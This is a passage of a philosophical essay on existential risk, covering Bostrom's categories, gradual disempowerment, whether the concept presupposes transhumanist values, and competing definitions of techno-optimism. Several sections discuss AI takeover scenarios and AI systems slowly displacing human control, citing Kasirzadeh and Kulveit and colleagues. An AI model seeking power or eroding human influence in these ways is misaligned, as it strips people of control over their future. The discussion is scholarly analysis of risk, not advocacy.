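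A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom concludes that the only protection may be a singleton, a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. But an authority that can stop harmful competition everywhere can probably stop progress too, so this remedy could itself cause a plateau. Bostrom acknowledges that such strong global coordination would carry its own existential risks. The argument also assumes that hobbies are a handicap, but some of what we value, such as curiosity, might be a competitive advantage.

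Subsequent ruination, unlike ephemeral realization, follows a start that really was sound. A thriving civilisation spread over many stars might, for instance, meet hostile aliens with better technology. Bostrom includes this class mainly for completeness. He thinks the risk may be low after a good start, and that people today can address it only by helping to bring about such a start.

### Facts and values

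Bostrom defines human extinction and permanent stagnation in descriptive terms. An observer who knew the whole of history could tell whether humanity had survived and whether it had reached maturity without any view about ethics. Identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a value judgement. Someone who thinks only conscious experience matters will see the machine civilisation as a total loss, but someone who also values knowledge for its own sake may not.

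Many people now alive would like to live long enough to become posthuman, and one might think that a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible. On that view, Bostrom noted in 2002, even a smooth transition to a splendid posthuman world would be a shriek if it took eighty years, because nearly everyone now alive would have died first. The 150,000 deaths occurring each day at the time would be part of a disaster already under way. He did not say whether this view is right.

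Being unsure about values is itself a source of risk. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that will grant humanity any one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed best but was dismally flawed.

### Losses with no decisive moment

Bostrom's classes largely leave open how fast a catastrophe arrives, but Ord wrote that by "catastrophe" he meant "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes this as typical of how people think about AI and contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from many AI systems build up and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

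Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake video and tailored propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society not already weakened by job losses and propaganda might have survived the same blackout.

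The obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and people have recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent. The scenario ends in what Bostrom would call a collapse and, as with the nuclear war, it is hard to explain why nobody ever rebuilds.

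*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose its future gradually, without a final shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and are often less responsive to them. If AI systems come to do most of the work, other governments could end up in a similar position.

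Humans can lose control without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power, because firms and countries that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that do not. Countermeasures can also backfire. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people come to rely on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, much like Bostrom's hobbyists. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential. That is less clear on Bostrom's definition, because he counts worthy successors as part of "humanity". If the AI systems had good lives and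 good values, the future could be a success even if people like us had little say in it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites the evolutionary whimper as a forerunner, but Bostrom's whimper happens after a posthuman civilisation has arisen, whereas gradual disempowerment could begin with ordinary commercial AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both this process and Kasirzadeh's in one category, "gradual or accumulative loss of control". People would experience the two quite differently, since everyone would notice a blackout on three continents but might hardly notice their own influence shrinking.

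Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so the process could branch or reverse. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the slide is inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that the same competitive pressures would weaken it. Neither side has measured how strong the resistance or the pressures are.

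### When a slow loss becomes permanent

Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. If people lost influence for forty years but could reverse the loss at any point in that time, no existential catastrophe would yet have occurred by Bostrom's definition, because the loss would not be permanent. There would still be an existential risk throughout, and it might be growing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also treats gradual disempowerment as existential only when the loss is permanent and no realistic means of restoring human influence remain.

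It is hard to say when recovery is "realistic", because people may be able to reverse a loss and still never do it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than relying on AI that no institution would find it rational to try. People might also stop wanting to reverse the loss. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity's control over its future includes the capacity to set new goals, which many small, sensible decisions to delegate could also erode.

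A loss that people could reverse but almost certainly won't should probably count as permanent. This fits Greaves's point that humanity may fail to act wisely. But calling such a loss permanent means forecasting how people will behave over a very long time, and there is little evidence for such forecasts.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which human skills fade as people leave the work to AI. The skills take 28 units of time to recover when people keep a fairly high capacity to relearn (0.25 on the model's scale) and about 78 when they keep almost none (0.01). The paper describes dependence in cases like the second as practically irreversible. But the skills still recover in the second case, and take less than three times as long as in the first, so the model gives little support to the idea of a permanent loss.

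People may fail to prevent a bad outcome even if they have a long time to reverse course. *The Future of Humanity* mentions what the geographer Jared Diamond calls "creeping normalcy," in which people may accept in small steps an outcome they would have fought if it had come all at once.

Gradual loss is also a problem for definitions that treat an existential catastrophe as an event. Suppose that each year of growing dependence on AI removes 5 per cent of the future's remaining expected value. After 45 years, 0.95⁴⁵ or about 10 per cent is left, so the loss meets even the stricter of Greaves's two thresholds, yet nobody could say in which year the catastrophe happened. Anyone using such a definition has to treat all 45 years as one event. Bostrom's definition avoids the problem because it requires the loss to be permanent and drastic, but does not require it to be sudden.

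## Whether the definition assumes a posthuman ideal

To call a future a loss, you need something better to compare it with. One objection to Bostrom's definition is that he always compares with a posthuman future, so only transhumanists have a reason to accept it. The objection has three premises:

1. Bostrom measures humanity's potential against what it could do at technological maturity.
2. A contented society that never advances is therefore an existential catastrophe.
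3. Only someone who already values a posthuman future would say so.

The 2002 paper makes the comparison openly. Bostrom calls an outcome a crunch if people survive but can never become posthuman, even if nobody suffers or does anything wrong. In one of his examples, "technological arrest", the engineering needed to become posthuman turns out to be too difficult. People might then live happily for as long as the Earth allowed, but the outcome would still be an existential disaster.

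When Bostrom switched to technological maturity in 2013, he argued that it matters because a mature civilisation could support astronomical numbers of very long and fulfilling lives, get more value out of each unit of matter and energy, and gather far more of both from space. Maturity is a weaker requirement than the old one because a mature society need not use its technology, so humanity could avoid stagnation without anyone becoming posthuman. But a society that never reached maturity would still count as stagnating, even if it were happy.

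It is harder to show that only a transhumanist would call this a catastrophe. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, comes close to making this claim in a note that calls the 2002 definition "highly theory-dependent" because it refers implicitly to a posthuman state that Bostrom assumes to be desirable. Verdoux also thinks we should try to create posthumans. The remark is accurate about crunches, but the general definition mentions only "potential", and people could have other reasons to think that a society permanently stuck at one level had lost something.

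### No technology, no chance

Bostrom drew a striking conclusion from his 2002 definition: without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil". The reasoning is short:

- Never becoming posthuman is an existential disaster.
- Nobody can become posthuman without advanced technology.
- Without advanced technology, an existential disaster is therefore certain.

Bostrom used this to argue that we should not blame technology for the large risks it brings. As he acknowledged, it follows from how he defined the term. It does not rest on a finding that societies with simple technology die out quickly. Someone who defines a wasted life as one in which you never climb Everest can prove in the same way that staying at home is certain to waste your life. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show how dangerous Everest is or why anyone should want to climb it.

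The definition can even reverse a comparison between two policies. Suppose that advanced technology brings a 20 per cent chance of extinction over the next few centuries and a 5 per cent chance of some other existential catastrophe, and that giving it up for good would leave only a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The total of 25 per cent is the lowest estimate that Bostrom considered reasonable in 2002, and the other figures are invented. The risk is then:

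- counting extinction only: 20 per cent with technology, 1 per cent without
- counting everything in Bostrom's definition: 25 per cent with technology, 100 per cent without

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats the argument as one of five reasons not to stop technological progress. It adds a premise missing from the 2002 passage, that humanity needs advanced technology to realise its full potential for creating value. Unlike a definition, this premise is a claim about what is valuable and how to get it, so a critic can usefully disagree with it.

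There is also an empirical argument that ends in nearly the same place. In an interview about *The precipice*, Ord noted that a typical species lasts about a million years, which corresponds to a natural extinction risk of roughly one in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, a society that could do nothing about it would have these chances of survival:

- for a million years: 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent
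- for ten million years: 0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005 per cent

Some species last much longer (horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years), but anyone who wants humanity to last a very long time has good reason to want technology. But they need not want posthumans. People with bodies and brains like ours could deflect asteroids, and Ord suggests that they could also cope with the brightening sun by shading the Earth, blocking about 1 per cent more sunlight every billion years.

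### Keeping the options open

In 2013 Bostrom gave a reason to avoid permanent stagnation that does not depend on knowing that posthuman lives would be better. He argued that our present understanding of value may be confused, and that we may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes. He concluded that we should preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. On this view, permanent stagnation is bad because a society that can never change course cannot correct a mistake about its values.

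An example shows how little sympathy for transhumanism the argument needs. Let a contented human world be worth 10. Suppose you think that a posthuman future has a 5 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 95 per cent chance of being worth nothing. Your choices have these expected values:

- stay human for ever: 10
- become posthuman now: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5
- find out first, then choose the better future: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5

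So you could be 95 per cent sure that the transhumanists are wrong and still object to a ban that nobody could ever lift.

Finding out may be dangerous, however, if it requires powerful technology. In this example, keeping the option open is worthwhile only if the added chance of losing everything is below about 31 per cent. Bostrom's 2002 estimate of the total risk was already close to that limit, at 25 per cent or more, and perhaps considerably more. The option also has no value to someone who is certain that no posthuman future could be better than a human one.

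Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, tries to undermine that certainty. Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy, and we may be just as unable to understand what posthumans would care about. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Some posthuman goods might therefore already be among our values without our knowing it. But the theory is equally compatible with people rejecting posthuman life once they fully understood it.

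Bostrom wants humanity to become far more intelligent and knowledgeable, better coordinated and more technologically capable, with uncorrupted values, before it makes its largest choices. This raises another difficulty if the intelligence comes from altering our brains, because we would have to go a long way towards becoming posthuman in order to decide whether to become posthuman. But the intelligence could come partly from better institutions, research and public debate, which *Transhumanist Values* also recommends.

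Ord more clearly separates protecting humanity from deciding what it should become. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity should first reach "existential security", with today's risks behind it and lasting safeguards in place. It could then spend centuries on what he calls the Long Reflection, a public conversation about what to do with its potential. That conversation would cover whether to alter our bodies and whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common. In the interview about *The precipice*, Ord said that remaining *Homo sapiens* indefinitely would take great effort, but that people could choose to do so. If becoming something else were a terrible mistake, it would be one more existential risk to avoid.

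This is about as neutral as the concept can get, since a posthuman future could be a success or a catastrophe. But someone would have to stop people from settling the question early. Ord does not want everyone to do as they like with genetic engineering in the meantime, whereas Bostrom holds that people should generally be free to choose their own enhancements. If parents could redesign their children during the debate, humanity might become posthuman family by family before it had decided whether to. Preventing this would take centuries of restrictions, and while they lasted the world would look much like one of Bostrom's plateaus.

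Some enthusiasts think Bostrom is too cautious. In a 2015 essay for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), the sociologist Steve Fuller called Bostrom's concept of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom treats risk as a threat instead of an opportunity. This fairly describes Bostrom's attitude to danger, but it does not answer the charge that his definition assumes a posthuman ideal, since someone can be cautious about danger and still hold that ideal.

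### Counting extinction alone

The simplest way to remove a posthuman ideal from the definition is to count only extinction as an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers such a definition: "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". It would exclude a contented society that never advances, at least while that society lasted, but it would also exclude a permanent tyranny.

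The word "premature" also makes it less neutral than it looks. On Bostrom's reading, a farming society that died out after a billion happy years would have died too soon, since it never reached technological maturity. Such a society would also die out before the heat death of the universe, which is Greaves's own example of an extinction that is not premature. A definition that requires *Homo sapiens* to survive is not neutral either, because it favours people who want to stay as they are.

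Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might help people with different values talk to each other, and might be more welcome in scientific settings. She is not convinced. People with different values will either agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, or agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and disagree about which events qualify. Neither seems clearly better for discussion.

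Torres instead suggested putting the values into the definition openly. An existential catastrophe would be one that befalls the present population or any future population that we care about. This definition gives sensible answers for anyone who knows what they care about, but a transhumanist and a critic would mean different things by the same term.

### Four test cases

The table shows how three definitions classify four cases, with the last case split in two:

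| Case | Bostrom (2013) | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Extinction of intelligent, sentient life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happy, low-technology world lasts a billion years | Catastrophe | Not while it lasts | Not while it lasts |
| Humans gradually become posthuman | Not if the result is desirable | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Someone painlessly kills everyone and replaces them with similar people | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
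| Conscious machines replace us | Not if their lives are good enough | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Unconscious machines replace us | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

*Brave New World*, Bostrom's example of a crunch, is a poor test of whether a happy world that never becomes posthuman is a catastrophe. The rulers in the novel condition and drug their subjects, so readers can object to it without wanting to be posthuman. A better test is a world where a billion free and healthy people farm, make music and raise children for a billion years. Bostrom uses roughly this future for his most conservative estimate of how much would be lost through extinction. By that estimate, these people have lost little or nothing, and their world seems like a catastrophe only when compared with far larger futures in space or in computers.

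Someone who isn't a transhumanist can still regret something about this world. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project. The project includes a more just society, the arts, the lives of our grandchildren, and a potentially endless search for knowledge. The farmers carry on most of this, but their science has stopped for good. On Adams's view, that would be a loss, though it is hard to see how it could be nearly as bad as everyone dying.

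In terms of expected value, their world might even be an improvement. Suppose an open future has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is 40, so a guaranteed happy world worth 50 would be better. Bostrom's definition still counts this as permanent stagnation, because it compares the farmers with what humanity could have become, regardless of how likely that was.

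Bostrom considers a gradual change into posthumans an easier case. He argues that a person can gain a great deal of health, memory or intelligence and remain the same person, as people do after an education or an unexpected cure. He thinks adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them. Ord compares humanity to a caterpillar that may need to become a butterfly.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom imagines instantly and painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with six billion new, very similar people. He says we should strongly resist this because "Human beings are not disposable." Yet it isn't an existential catastrophe by his definition, since humanity continues with its potential intact. In 2013 he also made the simplifying assumption that a life has the same value whether it already exists or has yet to begin, which makes it difficult to say what is wrong with the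 replacement at all.

This is consistent, because an act can be monstrous without being an existential catastrophe. But it complicates the claim that Bostrom simply wrote transhumanist values into his definition. He uses the case to argue that as many people as possible should have the chance to become posthuman, and that it would be wrong merely to add new posthumans to the existing population, and worse to replace that population with them. So his transhumanism, unlike his definition of existential risk, gives special weight to people now alive.

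The machine cases show that technology is not the whole ideal either. Bostrom counts a wealthy, technologically mature civilisation of unconscious machines as a catastrophe. Ord would accept digital beings as our "rightful heirs" if they could fulfil the potential we have, but not if they had very little value. Greaves adds that being replaced by unconscious machines need not be a catastrophe if the machines went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. All three judge successors by the value of the future they bring about, and none requires the successors to be human.

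### When becoming posthuman is the loss

Bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to change human nature, do not think it is enough for our successors to live well. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could destroy. The bioethicist Leon Kass has argued that our limits, including death, help make human life serious and meaningful. In 2013 Bostrom cited both when he acknowledged that people will dispute the value of fundamental changes to human nature.

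A bioconservative can use Bostrom's definition to argue that becoming posthuman would itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose that the most valuable futures are those in which people remain recognisably human. If everyone became posthuman and nobody could change back, humanity would permanently lose its potential for "desirable future development". The general definition of 2013 allows this conclusion, but it conflicts with the 2002 account of crunches, in which failing to become posthuman is the disaster.

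The case for keeping options open also helps bioconservatives, because people can lift a temporary ban on altering human nature but may not be able to undo the alterations. It does not support a permanent ban, which would rule out those alterations forever. Under moral uncertainty, both sides have reason to avoid irreversible steps, including the ones they most want to take.

Perhaps some people could remain human while others changed. Bostrom says that people should be free to stay as they are. But this would not satisfy Fukuyama, who worries about equality between the two groups, and those who stayed human might end up like Bostrom's hobbyists, with a tiny share of the world's wealth. Bioconservatives also have trouble saying which changes go too far, since few of them object to vaccination, which already enhances the natural immune system.

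### What a non-transhumanist can keep

Transhumanists need humanity to survive, and *Transhumanist Values* calls global security the most fundamental requirement of their project. But the case for preventing extinction does not depend on a posthuman future. Ord argues, among other things, that extinction would cut short the lives of everyone alive at the time and break a chain of some 10,000 generations who each passed on what they had inherited. Bostrom adds that if it is wrong to kill many people, it is presumably wrong to kill everyone.

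Most of what Bostrom says about survivable catastrophes also holds up. People have ordinary reasons to fear a collapse that leaves their descendants hungry for ever, or a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Anyone who thinks a good future requires someone to experience it can agree with him about unconscious machines.

Someone who is unsure about posthuman values still has a reason to keep a way out of the happy plateau, but Bostrom makes a stronger claim. He says that all his classes of existential catastrophe are comparable in seriousness to extinction, because each is "crushing" for almost all future generations. The farmers' lives are not crushing compared with ours, only compared with the lives people might have had with mature technology. A reader who doubts that those lives would be so much better has no reason to rank the farmers' world alongside extinction.

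## What counts as technological optimism

People use "technological optimism" for several different beliefs. Someone can think that mature technology would make life far better and still expect technology to kill everyone first. Whether that person is a technological optimist depends on which belief the term refers to.

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines technological optimism as the view that good outweighs bad in the world, or will in future, largely because of technology. He calls this a stance, meaning a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person commits to over time. He wants a definition precise enough to argue about rather than one that captures how people ordinarily talk.

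### When the good prevails

On this definition, improvement alone doesn't justify optimism. Danaher imagines a bad world in which the only change is that each person gets an extra ice cream every week. The world becomes slightly better but is still bad. Equally, someone who thinks life is very good does not become a pessimist by noticing that it could be slightly better. An optimist may even expect no improvement and worry mainly about losing what we have.

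Danaher uses "technology" mostly to mean the material tools that people use to achieve their goals, and he considers all of them together. Someone could be optimistic about gene editing alone, but he finds that less interesting.

His definition allows for stronger and weaker forms of optimism. The strongest optimist believes that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. A moderate optimist thinks the good will more likely than not prevail by a fair margin, with technology playing an important part. The weakest optimist thinks the good might prevail by a slim margin, with some help from technology.

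Any argument for techno-optimism then needs four premises:

- facts: what the world is like, or probably will be like
- values: the standards for judging those facts
- evaluation: by those standards, the good probably prevails
- technology: technology probably plays a key role in making this so

Danaher's main example is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that life expectancy, child mortality, poverty and much else have improved greatly over the past 250 to 300 years. A critic could accept all of Pinker's statistics and still reject the values premise, perhaps because they think a simple life is better than a rich one. Optimists can reply by pointing to many values at once, as Pinker does. A critic who doubts that more shopping makes life better will find it much harder to doubt that lower child mortality does.

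Peter Königs (2022) argues in *What is Techno-Optimism?* that Danaher's definition is too strict. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, he argues, even if she has never considered whether the world is good on balance. He adds that we care about techno-optimism because we want to know whether to welcome new technology, and for that we need to know only whether it will make things better or worse.

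We rarely know for certain how a technology will turn out, so Königs considers all the possible outcomes, how likely each one is and how good or bad it would be. He defines an optimist as someone who thinks this whole distribution is favourable, meaning that we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. In Königs's hardest case, a technology has about an 80 per cent chance of doing good overall and a 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He calls someone who believes this a pessimist, even though that person thinks the technology will probably do good. Danaher could call the same person a moderate optimist, provided the likely outcome is good enough and technology brings it about.

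Expected value alone does not settle the case in Königs's favour. Let the future be worth 100 if the technology works and 0 if everyone dies, so that its expected value is 0.80 × 100 = 80. Then:

- if the future without the technology is worth 50, the technology is favourable
- if the future without it is worth 90, the technology is unfavourable

Someone who thinks we could get most of the benefits later and more safely will set the second figure high and agree with Königs. He admits that many such distributions are hard to judge, and he does not say how small the risk of extinction would have to be before we should welcome superintelligent AI.

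### Five claims under one name

Königs's definition is more useful for deciding what to do, and Danaher's for deciding how to feel about the world. But people who call themselves techno-optimists, and their critics, often run together several claims that neither definition separates:

- people will build very powerful technology
- the benefits of technology have outweighed its harms so far
- technology will turn out well by default
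- technology will turn out well if people act wisely
- optimism is a useful attitude whatever the odds

### What people will build

Kurzweil is best known for a forecast. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress keeps speeding up. He estimates that the rate doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. One gets roughly this figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end:

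10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + … + 10 × 1,024 = 20,460 years

The sum is simple, but "progress" has no agreed unit. Bess, in *Appendix L*, also objects that exponential growth cannot be sustained in practice and that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. According to Bess, Kurzweil has one doubling take fourteen years and the next take seven. If the periods kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years.

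Kurzweil replies that growth stays finite, and that when one method reaches its limits another takes over. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth kind of computing hardware to continue the same trend. This explains how growth has lasted so long, but it does not guarantee a sixth kind. His forecast for AI can be right even if the general law is wrong. In 2001 he expected machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence before 2030, and according to the publisher's text for his 2024 book, he expects much the same by the end of the decade.

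A person can believe the forecast without being an optimist. Conference organisers often paired Kurzweil, as the optimist, with Bill Joy, as the pessimist, but Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy's view of what was feasible. On one panel, a Nobel laureate dismissed Joy's fears, saying that self-copying nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that the progress that would take a century at the current rate would happen in only 25 years.

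### The record so far

*A Critical Attitude to Technology*, an Oxford University Press textbook chapter, describes technological optimists as people who think humans are better off than ever, largely because of technology. They admit that some inventions have done more harm than good. In a 2017 interview with Fortune, Kurzweil agreed that life has clearly got better overall and suggested that people think otherwise partly because evolution made us sensitive to bad news.

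Danaher takes from the philosopher Nicholas Agar the objection that people may get used to each improvement and want more. Danaher answers that this applies to satisfaction but hardly to longer lives or fewer deadly illnesses. A person who lives to 150 has had more life than one who dies at 70, even if both are equally dissatisfied.

The environmental objection is more serious, because present comfort may depend on using up what later generations will need. Optimists reply that we are learning to get more from fewer resources. In one of Danaher's examples, an aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams in 2011. But total use of aluminium still rises if people buy more than 6.7 times as many cans. Critics say total resource use usually rises even as efficiency improves. Optimists can still hope that people will switch to other materials, as they have before.

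A record of good outcomes also doesn't show the risks people took to get them. If President Kennedy was anywhere near right about the chance of nuclear war, the second half of the twentieth century went well partly through luck. And no one would be alive to look back on a record that included human extinction. The benefits are still real, but they are weak evidence that we will also survive the next dangerous technology.

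### Good by default

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the investment firm a16z, takes the boldest position. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) declares that there is "no material problem" that more technology cannot solve, including problems that technology created. He thinks markets and technology form a "techno-capital machine" that produces growth forever. He lists "existential risk" first among the names for what he calls a campaign of demoralization, and he proposes to explain to frightened people that their fears are unwarranted. His firm was still promoting the manifesto in January 2026, when it reposted a conversation about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023).

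Andreessen supports his claim with a list of problems that technology solved, such as hunger with the Green Revolution, darkness with electric light, and pandemics with vaccines. In each case enough people survived the problem to solve it. If something kills everyone, nobody is left to invent a solution. So even if Andreessen is right about every problem that people live long enough to work on, existential risk is no less serious.

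The manifesto isn't entirely consistent about whether progress happens by itself. Andreessen wants people to deliberately speed up technology to "ensure the fulfillment" of Kurzweil's law, but a law should not need their help. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who considers optimism a duty because the future is open and we are all responsible for it. On the most charitable reading, Andreessen expects technology to turn out well as long as nobody obstructs it.

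Andreessen calls his techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one, and says he is no utopian. Meyer (2023) disputes both points in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and Ashcroft argues more generally in *Techno-optimists will doom us all* that all technology is political. They have a point, since Andreessen spends much of the manifesto defending free markets and attacking central planning. His optimism depends on this argument, because something has to select good technologies over bad ones, and he trusts markets to do it.

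Danaher doubts that markets are enough. Markets select profitable ideas and democracies select ideas that please a majority, but neither process specifically favours ideas that make the good prevail. Andreessen can answer that profit and human welfare have gone together fairly well for 300 years. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, argues similarly that each step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market, so developers have strong reasons to make it useful. But he also warns that military powers may race to build superintelligence and neglect safety on the way. The need for market acceptance doesn't address this danger, because people can't refuse somebody else's weapon the way they can refuse to buy a bad product.

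### Good if people act wisely

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil warned that an ordinary college laboratory would soon be able to make pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He expected constructive uses to win out, but he never relied on markets alone. He also wanted regulation, better defences and "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous inventions while keeping the field as a whole. For instance, nanotechnologists would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

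Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people can manage such dangers. When viruses appeared, many people feared for the networks, but defences improved and the damage stayed small compared with the benefits. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that people would respond far more seriously to a threat that did. They probably would, but programmers improved their defences by studying past attacks, which doesn't work against a danger that allows only one mistake. In 2024 he gave the better example of countries with nuclear weapons, which have refrained from nuclear war for decades, and he called himself "cautiously optimistic" about AI.

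Danaher defends a version of this claim. He thinks strong techno-optimism is indefensible because we know too little about future technology to be confident about it. Past innovation has come in unpredictable bursts, and technology does not determine how it is used. But he considers it reasonable to believe that technology could help the good to prevail, and that the outcome depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together. They would need institutions that produce ideas, choose the beneficial ones and turn them into working technology.

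The claim that wise action leads to a good outcome is almost trivial if acting wisely just means doing whatever leads to one. It becomes informative when someone says what wise action would consist of, as Kurzweil does with his self-copying machines. It also rules out the fatalist view that powerful technology will destroy us whatever we do. But it leaves open whether people will in fact be wise, so someone can accept it and still be quite pessimistic.

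### Optimism as an attitude

Max More's Extropian principles are mostly about how to live. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists "perpetual progress" first and describes it as seeking more intelligence, indefinite lifespans and expansion into space "without end". An earlier version called this principle "boundless expansion". More (2000) explained in an email that the old name had made many people think of growth for its own sake and of paving over the universe.

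Progress cannot be perpetual if the universe is heading for heat death. Danaher's best answer is that physics is incomplete and may allow some escape, perhaps into new universes. He calls this very speculative, and it supports only the weakest kind of optimism, the view that endless progress is possible. Perpetual progress can still be a goal without being guaranteed. More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, says that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable.

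"Practical optimism" is the third principle in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, an email to fellow Extropians (More, 1998). It means acting on positive expectations, and More contrasts it with faith that God, the state or extraterrestrials will solve our problems. He had previously called it "dynamic optimism", but proposed "practical" because it suggested an optimism that was both active and critical. The principles also favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", which would not fit in Andreessen's manifesto.

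In *Dynamic Optimism*, an essay that Fabulich (1997) reposted to a mailing list, More describes optimism as a commitment to look for opportunities and act on them, not just a detached estimate of how likely good and bad events are. He calls anyone who merely believes that all will be well a "foolish optimist". His evidence comes largely from the psychologist Martin Seligman. In one study, the insurer Met Life hired 1,000 salespeople, half of them optimists and half pessimists according to a questionnaire. The optimists sold 8 per cent more in the first year and 31 per cent more in the second. The company also hired 129 optimists who had failed its normal selection test, and in their second year they outsold the pessimists by 57 per cent.

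Insurance agents do better if they keep trying after a refusal, and each refusal does little harm. With an engineered virus, confidence might make people work harder on a vaccine, or it might make them think they don't need a secure laboratory. Seligman's results don't show which effect would be larger.

Danaher similarly argues that if humanity as a whole believes it can use technology well, it is more likely to try, and so more likely to succeed. The philosopher Alexander Wilson has mocked such reasoning as a belief that the future reaches back to reward the hopeful, which is unfair to Danaher, because his argument relies on beliefs affecting what people do. But the studies he cites are about individuals, such as patients and couples, whereas humanity's use of technology also depends on rival governments cooperating. His best defence is that he recommends hope only together with action,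 which can include building safeguards.

### Expecting the worst

A person who expects a high chance of catastrophe can still hold most of these views. Many people are afraid because they accept Kurzweil's forecast. They can also agree with Pinker about the past, since a catastrophe can follow 300 years of progress.

They can even be confident that technology would turn out well in wise hands. Suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 4 per cent if people act wisely and 60 per cent if they don't, and that there is only a one in four chance that they will. The total risk is:

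0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 60 = 46 per cent

If the chance of wise action rose to one in two, the risk would fall to 32 per cent. So someone with these beliefs has a strong reason to adopt practical optimism in More's sense if it makes people act more wisely, but a reason to avoid it if it makes them careless.

Whether this person is an optimist depends on the definition. By Danaher's, they could be a moderate optimist, since there is a 54 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the good might then prevail. By Königs's, it depends on what would happen without the technology. If humanity faced a 60 per cent risk of extinction anyway, a technology that lowered the risk to 46 per cent would be favourable, and they would be an optimist about it. This seems to conflict with his remark that someone who sees a significant chance of a technology destroying civilisation "hardly qualifies as an optimist",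 but the remark makes sense if he assumes that the status quo is fairly safe.

People who think technology poses an existential risk cannot accept that it will turn out well by default. So they cannot accept Andreessen's assurance that their fears are unwarranted, though they may share his enthusiasm for nuclear power and vaccines.

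## Whether transhumanism implies technological optimism

Someone who fears that technology will destroy humanity can easily reject Andreessen's optimism. It is harder to say whether they can also be a transhumanist, because transhumanists want people to develop some of the technologies that such a person fears.

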